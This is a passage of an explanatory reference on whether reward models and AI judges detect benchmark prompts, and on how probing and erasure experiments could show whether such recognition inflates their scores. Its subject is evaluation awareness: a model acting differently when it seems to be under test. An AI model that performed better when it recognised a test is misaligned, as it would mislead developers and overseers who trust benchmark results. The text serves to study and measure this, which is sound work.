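# Whether reward models and AI judges distinguish benchmark inputs from real traffic

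## What reward models and AI judges do, and how they are tested

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good the response is. Developers make one by adapting a language model and training it on many preferences, each recording which of two responses a person or another model picked as better. An AI judge is a general language model used without that adaptation. Given written instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, it writes a score, a label or a choice. The word "grader" covers both. Developers use graders in place of human raters, whose time is expensive, but the graders' errors can pass into the models they grade.

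Researchers test graders on reward benchmarks, which are fixed sets of comparisons with the better response marked. Graders that pick the marked response more often rank higher. But benchmark prompts tend to look different from what people type into a chatbot, and a language model may detect the difference. Does a grader have an internal signal that distinguishes benchmark inputs from real users' requests? If so, does that signal change its verdicts and raise its benchmark scores?

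Suppose a reward model scores responses to two prompts. One is a competition maths problem from a published test set, written in full sentences and with a single right answer. The other is "this crashes on empty input—fix it", which *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of how a user might put a request to a coding agent. Say the model picks the better response 95 times in 100 for the maths problem and 75 times in 100 for the bug fix. These figures alone can't show whether something in the network responds to the look of a test problem and makes the model grade more carefully, or whether bug fixes for vague requests are just harder to grade.

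### Three kinds of grader, and their uses

The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer. The model processes the prompt and response together, and the extra layer turns its internal activations at the last token into a single score, as Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A generative judge still produces ordinary text. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tell the judge to compare two answers, explain its comparison briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and end with a letter for the winner or a tie. These instructions make clear that the task is evaluation, but not whether the judge itself is being evaluated, which is the question that matters here.

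The remaining kind is a by-product. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chat model on preferences with no separate reward model, yet the trained model implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the tuned model gives the response, π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model from which tuning began, and β a constant. A response gets a high reward if tuning made it more likely. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that leaving out the reference model cut the benchmark average of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from 82.2 to 64.2, and that using the wrong one brought a model close to chance.

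Graders do several jobs. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering, where developers rank candidate responses and train on the best. AI judges decide the results of public chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A developer who picks a grader by its benchmark rank assumes that the rank will hold in the job the grader is used for.

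### From preferences to scores

The training data for a reward model consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. To get from pairs to scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as exp(r), the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

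P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

With response 1 as the chosen one, training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂) = log[1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

averaged over all pairs. Take a chosen response with a score of 2.0 and a rejected one with 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model puts the chance that the chosen response wins at σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. Swap the scores and the chance falls to 0.18 while the loss rises to 1.70. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the loss, which pulls the two scores apart in the right direction.

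Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability, the loss nor the winner. So if a reward model gave every response to a benchmark prompt three extra points, its scores would depend on the kind of prompt, but its accuracy on preference pairs would stay the same. A sign that the prompt comes from a benchmark can change the verdict only if it affects one response's score more than the other's.

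### How RewardBench turns scores into accuracy

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first general toolkit for testing reward models, and a year later Malik and colleagues still called it the most widely used. Its four main sections hold 2,985 preference pairs.

| Section | Pairs | Source of the prompts | What is wrong with the rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench (general chat tests) | A weaker model wrote it, or it had a much lower rating |
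| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench and LLMBar (trick questions for AI judges) | It is slightly worse, or answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and 200 newer refusal prompts | It helps with a harmful request, or refuses a harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | MATH (competition problems) and HumanEvalPack (code) | It contains an error or a bug |

A reward model scores the chosen and the rejected response separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher, whether by 0.01 or by 10. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so random guessing would average about 50%. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model when the paper came out, scored 76.8% on Chat Hard, or about 350 wins in 456 pairs. The overall score is a weighted average of the four main sections and a fifth, made of older preference test sets, which counts half as much as each of the others.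 Maths and code make up 48% of the pairs in the main sections but, because of this weighting, only 22% of the final score.

The team built most of the contrasts deliberately. In the easiest chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. In many of the code pairs, the two versions differ by only one or two tokens. People checked the pairs by hand and threw out about a tenth of the MT-Bench completions. Lambert and colleagues still warned that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain artifacts, which are accidental patterns that predict the right answer without reflecting quality. In the maths pairs, the chosen solution is a reference answer and the rejected one came from a model, so a difference in style could reveal which is which. They also warned of possible contamination, or overlap between training data and the test,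 because some models on the leaderboard might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data.

That second worry is more pressing because reward benchmarks often reuse prompts. About 93% of the prompts in RewardBench's four main sections come from earlier evaluations, and the only exceptions are the 200 refusal pairs. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier reward benchmarks, or parts of them, and found previously unseen prompts in only one. Three of the others (RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench) draw on RewardBench's own pool of prompts. Their successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, takes most of its prompts from unreleased user chats. The language model underlying a grader may therefore well have already seen the prompts in a typical reward benchmark, along with a good deal of text about them.

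### How benchmark prompts differ from real traffic

Real traffic means the prompts that people or programs send to a deployed model for their own purposes. The most detailed measurement of how it differs from benchmark inputs concerns coding agents, not graders. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests from developers' real sessions with coding agents to 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from curated GitHub issues. Requests that stated little beyond the problem made up 88% of the real prompts and 7% of the benchmark items. In tone, 87% of the real prompts were casual, and 94% of the benchmark items were formal. Length differed less, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters and conventional benchmarks averaging 1,672 to 2,776.

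Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, and seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average. Much of the drop probably came from missing information rather than from the text looking less like a test. In controlled comparisons, casual wording alone had small effects that varied by model, whereas stating the desired behaviour of a bug fix raised success by about 8 points. A difference in a grader's accuracy between tidy and untidy prompts could likewise come from missing information rather than style.

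Benchmark inputs and real traffic also differ in format, but a prompt's format doesn't always match its origin. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It compared multiple-choice questions and structured word problems from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) with free-form opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats. The study had to match the two groups for length before comparing them. It also rewrote some of the user messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, producing prompts that came from real users but looked like benchmark items. Such prompts also occur naturally. For example, the maths section of RewardBench 2 comes from real chats, and one of its items, which a user probably pasted into a chatbot, gives the three angles of triangle ABC and asks what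 kind of triangle it is.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes users who spread their intent over several turns and mix tasks with clarifications and small talk. The main sections of RewardBench, by contrast, contain only single-turn prompts.

Code makes up a third of RewardBench's main pairs, while computer programming accounts for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by a co-author of a large study of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking together account for nearly 80%. RewardBench leaves out images and other media, which had reached 7.8% of messages according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026). These shares depend heavily on whose traffic is counted. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, with data from September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts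 and the coding agent Codex, so it likely understates technical use. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from several chatbots, technical help had its highest share on Claude, at 17.0%, while 63.3% of requests to Perplexity were for information.

Most outside researchers have no access to company logs and use public ones instead. The best known is WildChat, whose makers offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations and found that writing was the largest group of topics and translation the most frequent single category. WildChat's traffic is real but not typical. *How2Everything* (2026) found its mix of requests skewed relative to ChatGPT's own, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compared WildChat's users with Bing Copilot's,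 cautions that results from WildChat may not hold for the average user. A classifier that separates RewardBench from WildChat might therefore be relying partly on features specific to WildChat, which other real traffic may not share.

### Three links

Benchmark recognition inflates a grader's results only if a signal distinguishing benchmark inputs from real traffic is present, the grader uses it, and using it raises the benchmark score. No published study appears to test all three conditions in one grader, and evidence for one condition does not establish the next.

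Presence is the easiest to test. A benchmark signal is information in a grader's internal activations that separates benchmark inputs from real traffic. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. They run both kinds of prompt through the model, record the activations at some layer, train the probe on them, and test it on new prompts. They usually measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen benchmark prompt higher than a randomly chosen user prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not what that information is (lettered answer options might be enough) or whether the model uses it.

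A reward model's activations can carry a signal that a prompt comes from a benchmark without that signal affecting the score. At the last layer, the score is a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, and a probe computes a different weighted sum, v·h. If benchmark prompts shift h in a direction at right angles to w, the probe could reach an AUROC of 1 while the shift added nothing to the score. To show that the model uses the signal, an experimenter has to change the signal while holding the task and the responses fixed, and check whether the verdict changes.

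A signal that changes a grader's verdicts may not make the grader more accurate. If the signal flips 60 verdicts in 1,000 preference pairs, 40 from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If 30 flip each way, accuracy stays the same, although the grader used the signal just as often. Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that would disappear on real traffic of equal difficulty and label quality. If a grader scores 90% on a benchmark and 75% on users' prompts, vaguer requests, closer pairs of responses and noisier labels could account for the whole 15-point gap, even if the grader doesn't recognize the benchmark.

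## How recognising a benchmark could raise a grader's score

A grader's accuracy on a preference pair depends only on which response it scores higher, so recognising a benchmark can raise accuracy only if it changes the two scores by different amounts. This limit doesn't apply to every use of a grader or to every kind of judge.

### A signal from the prompt alone cancels

Let g(x) be an amount that a reward model adds to the score of every response to prompt x. With y₁ as the chosen response and y₂ as the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins is

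σ([r(x, y₁) + g(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + g(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

and g(x) drops out, however large it is. This is a standard result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and notes that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, draw the consequence for testing: pairwise accuracy, rankings within a prompt and best-of-N choices all stay exactly the same. The same goes for RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues ask a grader to find the best of four responses instead of two.

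Bradley-Terry training uses the same differences, so it neither encourages nor discourages a prompt-only term. Some reward models instead learn by regression to predict the ratings that people gave to single responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the regression loss penalizes a prompt-only term that departs from the prompt's average rating.

A shift in the activations can therefore be harmless to the verdict even if it isn't at right angles to the scoring weights w. Suppose recognising a benchmark moves the last-token activations by the same vector d for both responses. The margin, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is then

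w·(h₁ + d) − w·(h₂ + d) = w·(h₁ − h₂)

Even if an experimenter found the signal with a perfect probe and showed that it raises raw scores by several points, that would be no reason to expect higher accuracy. Multiplying every margin by a positive number wouldn't improve accuracy either, because it would change the model's confidence but not which response wins.

### How the signal can change the winner

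The signal has to interact with something that differs between the responses. No published work appears to apply the cancellation to benchmark recognition, so the model and worked examples below are this reference's own analysis. Write the score as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + g(x) + λ·b(x)·f(y)

Here u is the score without any benchmark signal. The term b(x) is 1 if the model's activations mark the prompt as a benchmark item and 0 if they don't, f(y) is 1 if the response has some feature and 0 if it lacks it, and λ is the extra credit for having that feature on a recognised prompt. The margin becomes

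[u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] + λ·b(x)·[f(y₁) − f(y₂)]

A boxed final answer is a realistic example of the feature, because Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that only the chosen response has one in RewardBench's maths pairs. If the margin without the signal is −0.3, the model gives the better response a win probability of about 0.43 and picks the wrong one. If λ is 0.8 and the prompt looks like a benchmark item, the margin rises to +0.5 and the probability to about 0.62, so the model picks the right one. When a user asks the same question in casual words, b(x) is 0, so the margin returns to −0.3 and the model picks the wrong response again.

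| Which response has the boxed answer | Prompt looks like a benchmark item | Prompt looks like a user's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chosen one | +0.5, right | −0.3, wrong |
| Both, or neither | −0.3, wrong | −0.3, wrong |
| Only the rejected one | −1.1, wrong | −0.3, wrong |

The gain in accuracy depends on how many pairs the model gets narrowly wrong. With λ at 0.8 and the box always on the chosen response, the signal corrects only pairs with a margin between −0.8 and 0. If a model gets 870 of 1,000 pairs right without the signal, 90 wrong by less than 0.8 and 40 wrong by more, recognition raises its accuracy from 87% to 96%. A model with few narrow errors would gain little, even if its activations clearly marked the prompts as benchmark items.

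It also matters which response has the feature. If benchmark builders assigned boxes at random, the signal would make some narrowly correct verdicts wrong. An accurate model usually has more narrowly correct verdicts than narrowly wrong ones, so its score would probably fall.

Recognition could also change the weight on a substantive feature, such as correctness. Suppose the margin of −0.3 is the sum of +0.5 for the chosen response's correctness and −0.8 for its plainer style. If recognition doubles the weight on correctness, the margin becomes 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 and the verdict flips. The grader would really be grading more carefully on the benchmark, so its score would accurately reflect its performance there but would still be a poor guide to how well it grades responses to users' prompts.

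### Where a prompt-only term does matter

A bonus for benchmark-like prompts cancels out only when the responses being compared answer the same prompt. Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 2.0 as training data, and the reward model adds 3 points on benchmark-like prompts. A poor response that would otherwise score 1.0 then passes with 4.0 if its prompt looks like a test item, while a better response to a user's prompt fails with 1.8.

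Real reward models' average scores do differ widely between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, and estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with about zero for the human ratings. Much of this between-prompt variation remained when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Recognising a type of prompt therefore can't be the whole cause, and the responses themselves must account for a good part of the variation.

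They also tested the effect of removing such levels. On the older HelpSteer dataset, they kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses, first using raw scores and then after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference responses. The subtraction did not change any ranking within a prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the mean helpfulness of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the prompt-level part of the scores held useful information about quality, which a developer would lose by removing that part as a precaution against benchmark effects. Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

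Developers sometimes correct for offsets by hand. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, noticed that a reward model often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They suspected a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from all scores in the smaller model's dataset and 0.05 from those in one of the other datasets before selecting the best pairs. They did not look for the optimal correction.

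Averages and correlations over many prompts have the same weakness. If a developer compares the mean reward on a test set with the mean on live traffic, an extra 3 points on test prompts will look like a drop in quality after release. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts, and picking the top-scored response captured 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. If benchmark-like prompts also had higher labels, a signal that depended only on the prompt could raise the overall correlation without helping the judge choose between responses to the same prompt.

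In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 3 points to each gives 4, 5 and 6, which normalize to the same values. A bonus that depends only on the prompt therefore doesn't affect training, but one that also depends on the response can. For example, if boxed answers earn extra credit on benchmark-like prompts, GRPO reinforces boxing on those prompts.

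With one response per prompt there is no group to average over, so one version of the algorithm in *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes rewards across the whole batch instead. In a batch of two prompts whose responses both deserve a 2, both rewards equal the average and training favours neither. If one response gets 3 extra points, its reward is 1.5 above the new average and the other's is 1.5 below, before scaling. Training then makes one response more likely and the other less likely, although they are equally good. Over many samples these effects average out, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one and cannot all rise together. *Direct Preference Optimization* likewise finds that rewards differing only by a prompt-level term have the same optimal policy, but warns that without a correction for that term, training could become noisy and unstable.

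### Judges that read both responses together

An AI judge may compare two responses side by side without scoring either one. Its verdict is a function J(x, y₁, y₂) of the whole input, and this function need not reduce to a difference between two scores in which g(x) cancels.

A judge comparing two responses sometimes doesn't score each one independently and then compare the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that this method is always transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes language models' pairwise preferences as frequently intransitive, and no fixed set of scores can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Stronger judges produce fewer cycles, but even a judge that produces none could change how it compares responses when a prompt looks like a test.

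Recognising a benchmark could raise a judge's score by weakening its bias toward whichever response comes first. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the second response is better by 0.3. On ordinary prompts the judge gives the first response a bonus of 0.4 and wrongly picks it. On prompts that look like tests the bonus shrinks to 0.1, so the judge picks the second response. The benchmark cue changes the winner even though neither response has a special format. Averaging the margins from both orders would remove this particular effect.

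A judge's choice between two responses may be easy to change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two responses differed on average by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, with no significant preference for either. When it had to choose between them, it still picked winners, and often picked differently when the comparison was repeated. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, wordy or flattering responses influenced side-by-side comparisons more than separate scores. Neither study varied whether the prompt looked like a benchmark item, so they show only that small influences can matter in side-by-side comparisons.

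Asking the judge to score each response separately restores most of the cancellation, but written scores are coarse and have a maximum. If two responses deserve 8 and 9 out of 10 and recognition adds 2 points to each, both get 10 and tie. Ties are already common. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. On a set of 7,000 matched pairs, side-by-side judging cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and picked the better response far more often. A developer who scores responses separately to limit prompt effects may therefore lose a good deal of accuracy.

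### A formal definition of inflation

To make the definition of inflation exact, sort all preference pairs into groups that match on difficulty and label quality. Let pᵢ be the share of benchmark pairs in group i and aᵢ the grader's accuracy on them, and let p′ᵢ and a′ᵢ be the same quantities for real traffic. The total gap in accuracy then splits in two:

benchmark accuracy − traffic accuracy = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − p′ᵢ)a′ᵢ

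The sum Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) is the inflation, and the rest of the gap comes from the mix of items. Suppose that, for the grader that scores 90% on a benchmark and 75% on users' prompts, easy pairs make up 80% of the benchmark but 40% of the traffic. Suppose also that its accuracy on easy pairs is 95% on the benchmark and 93% on traffic, while its accuracy on hard pairs is 70% on the benchmark and 63% on traffic. The inflation is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 percentage points, and the other 12 points arise because a larger share of users' pairs are hard.

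The measure of difficulty must not come from the grader under test. If researchers called a pair easy because this grader got it right, matching pairs on difficulty would remove the gap they wanted to measure. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes a related point about using probes to detect contamination. A probe that reads activations after the answer may pick up the model's competence on the item, in which case its result would restate the accuracy gap without explaining it.

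In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring such a quantity, though for models that answer questions rather than for graders. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions. To check that the difficulty matched, they used models that predate the benchmark and so couldn't have learned from it. They also checked whether people could tell the two sets apart. Participants asked to find the new question among three succeeded 31.3% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. Some of the twenty models they then tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions.

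Their method measures how much a model gains from a benchmark being public. It would miss most of the gain from recognising a benchmark by its style, because new questions that are indistinguishable from the old ones should be just as recognisable. Measuring that gain requires comparison questions that are equally difficult but look like real requests.

### Four explanations of a high score

Besides recognising a benchmark, a grader may have memorised some or all of its items, which could also make it do better there than in use. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how large this effect can be in models that answer questions. Adding three copies of six benchmarks to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score on them by 10.8 points, compared with a model trained only on other data. But Braun, reviewing earlier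 work, notes that a model can store an item without using it. A grader that has memorised a maths problem doesn't necessarily rank two solutions to it any better.

Alternatively, the grader may rely on an artifact in both tests and real use. Length is the usual example. People often prefer detailed responses, which have more words, so reward models learn to favour longer responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this bias. Such a grader doesn't distinguish tests from real traffic. It does better on the benchmark because the artifact points to the right answer more reliably there.

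The benchmark may also have easier pairs or cleaner labels, which is the only explanation that involves no inflation. The scoring rule alone can produce a large gap. If a grader prefers the right response to any given wrong one 90% of the time, independently for each, it will pick the right one out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). Part of the drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 may come from this change from two responses to four.

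The four explanations predict different results in four experiments. The reframing experiment rewrites each prompt in a user's casual words but keeps the task, the information and the responses the same. The format swap exchanges the formats of the chosen and rejected responses. The fresh-items experiment uses new items of equal difficulty, made by the same process as the old ones. Erasure removes the benchmark signal from the grader's activations. The predictions are this reference's own and concern accuracy on the benchmark.

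| Explanation | Prompt reframed | Response format swapped | Fresh items | Signal erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | Falls | Falls if the signal favours a format, but only on prompts that look like tests | No change, since the new items look like tests too | Falls |
| Memorised items | Falls only if recall depends on the wording | Falls only if recall depends on the format | Falls | Little change |
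| Artifacts used everywhere | No change | Falls if the artifact is the format, on any kind of prompt | No change, since the new items have the same artifact | No change |
| Easier or cleaner items | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Combining a format swap with reframing can distinguish recognition from an artifact that the grader uses everywhere, which a format swap alone can't do. In the boxed-answer example, moving the box from the chosen response to the rejected one lowers the margin by 1.6, from +0.5 to −1.1, when the prompt looks like a test. When the prompt looks like a user's request, the margin stays at −0.3. A grader that gave boxes 0.8 points of credit everywhere would show the same drop under both wordings, so the evidence for recognition is the difference between the two drops. This test works only if the casual wording keeps everything the grader needs, which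 Kim and colleagues' results with coding agents suggest is hard to ensure.

The most direct test is to erase the direction v that a probe has learned and check whether the verdicts change. Researchers scale v to length 1 and replace the activations h with h − (v·h)v, which leaves nothing along v. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced this kind of test for language models, found that a property can be easy to read from the activations even if the model doesn't use it for its main task. Removing any direction does some damage, so a sound experiment also removes random directions and compares the damage, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes.

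In a reward model, the effect of erasing v also depends on the layer. Erasing it at the last layer changes the margin by −(w·v)·[v·(h₁ − h₂)], which is zero if the signal is equally strong for both responses. This is true even if the signal has already changed the output of an earlier layer in a way that raises the boxed answer's score. To remove that effect, researchers would have to erase the signal before it combines with the features of the response.

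It is also hard to know what the erasure removes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes trained on benchmark items and chat messages mainly track the format of the prompt. Erasing the direction such a probe finds might stop a grader from detecting that a question has lettered options, which is information it needs to grade the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists clean removal of the target property among the method's assumptions. One safeguard is to run the same erasure on real users' prompts of equal difficulty, including some with lettered options. If accuracy falls on those prompts too, the erased direction probably carried information the grader needs for ordinary grading.

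## Probes for an evaluation signal inside language models

An erasure experiment first requires a direction that separates benchmark inputs from real traffic. Since 2025, several groups have looked for such directions in general language models. Developers build graders from these models, but none of the groups probed a reward model or a model acting as a judge. Their results are therefore evidence about whether the models that graders start from contain a benchmark signal, but not about whether reward-model training preserves it. The groups usually describe the contrast as evaluation versus deployment, but they often test their probes on benchmark items and chat logs, which is close to the contrast that matters for graders.

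Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does. But *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question itself mentions testing, so it may create the awareness they want to measure. With a probe, researchers can read the model's activations on an ordinary prompt without asking it anything.

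### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with contrast prompts, which should differ only in whether the model appears to be under test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 matched pairs from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

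The researchers run each prompt through the model and record the activations a at one layer, often at the last token, where the model has processed the whole prompt. In a large model, a is a list of several thousand numbers. They average these lists over each set of prompts and subtract:

v = (mean of a over test prompts) − (mean of a over deployment prompts)

They then scale v to length 1. If a had only two numbers, averages of (2, 2) and (0, 1) would give v = (2, 1), or about (0.89, 0.45) after scaling. The probe's score for a new prompt is v·a. A prompt at (2, 0) scores 1.79 and one at (0, 1) scores 0.45, so the probe ranks the first as more test-like.

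Some researchers instead use logistic regression, which adjusts a list of weights w and a constant c to bring σ(w·a + c), with σ as in the Bradley-Terry formula, close to 1 for test prompts and close to 0 for deployment prompts. This usually separates the training prompts better than a difference of averages does, but it also uses any accidental difference between the two sets.

The last step is to score new prompts, preferably from datasets that weren't used to build the probe, and compute the AUROC. Researchers usually repeat this at every layer and report the best one. With 80 layers, the highest AUROC tends to look good even if the signal is weak, so a strict test is to choose the layer on one dataset and report the result on another.

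### What probes have found

Later work followed the approach Nguyen and colleagues used on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built a probe from each of six contrast sets at each of the model's 80 layers and tested all 480 on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose prompts are labeled as testing or deployment. The best probe from each contrast set reached an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83, and the highest-scoring one was built from SAD itself. Nguyen and colleagues preferred a probe built from simple questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each paired with opposite answers. It reached 0.816 at layer 23 and generalized best to other datasets, which included TruthfulQA for evaluation and WildChat for deployment.

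For comparison, random directions at the same layer reached 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. The probe's figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the layer by its AUROC on SAD and then reported the same AUROC, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the probe and these baselines. A more serious limitation is that length and special characters are only two of many surface features that could separate the prompts.

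It is also unclear what this probe's direction represents. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the answer token when building the probe, but averaged over all the tokens of a prompt when using it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method and warns against reading the sign of such scores as simply more test-like or more deployment-like. If Nguyen and colleagues subtracted in the order they describe, they built the direction from testing activations minus deployment activations, so high scores should have marked prompts as test-like. In their results, low scores did. An AUROC far above or below 0.5 shows that the probe separates the two kinds of prompt, but a reversed ranking gives less reason to think that the direction means "I am being tested".

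*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same questions and SAD test to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. It reports that probes separate the prompts better in larger models, following a power law. Several problems weaken this conclusion. The study measured the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranked prompts backwards at 0.3 counted as much as one that ranked them correctly at 0.7. It then took the best layer, which favours larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from. It also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing earlier work that had found signs of benchmark contamination in them. Gemma-3-27B was an outlier among the models it kept, and the upper end of the curve depends on a single 70-billion-parameter model. One 20-billion-parameter model also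 had a much higher peak with its default chat template (the standard text that marks whose turn it is to speak) than with two alternatives.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a later study, casts more doubt on the power law. It used Nguyen and colleagues' method to probe 35 models, and its highest AUROC on SAD was 0.860, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues reported 0.816 in a model about 70 times as large. The best layer was at a median of 46% of the way through the network. If graders are similar, an erasure experiment would have to intervene near the middle rather than at the last layer.

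Heidari and colleagues kept the contrast prompts and the test prompts further apart. They built directions from the 16 pairs in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, then tested whether these directions could separate WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. They repeated the test with ten samples of 200 prompts each. At the best layer, every model's AUROC was above 0.7, higher than random directions achieved. Results varied by layer. In the Olmo models, some layers ranked the prompts backwards. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and around chance after that.

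Heidari and colleagues also examined checkpoints of two Olmo models at four stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the versions after instruction tuning, DPO, and reasoning training. The base models already separated the prompts, and instruction tuning made the separation clearer. After that the direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between any two of the later stages (1 means the same direction). The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. A model can therefore have the signal without learning from preferences, and a grader built from either a base model or an instruction-tuned one would probably start with some version of it.

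### Format or evaluation?

A probe that separates benchmark items from chat messages might only be detecting their layout. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this in their probe, which tended to label more structured prompts as tests. It also mislabelled some user requests that resembled maths benchmarks, including a request for the least common values in a list.

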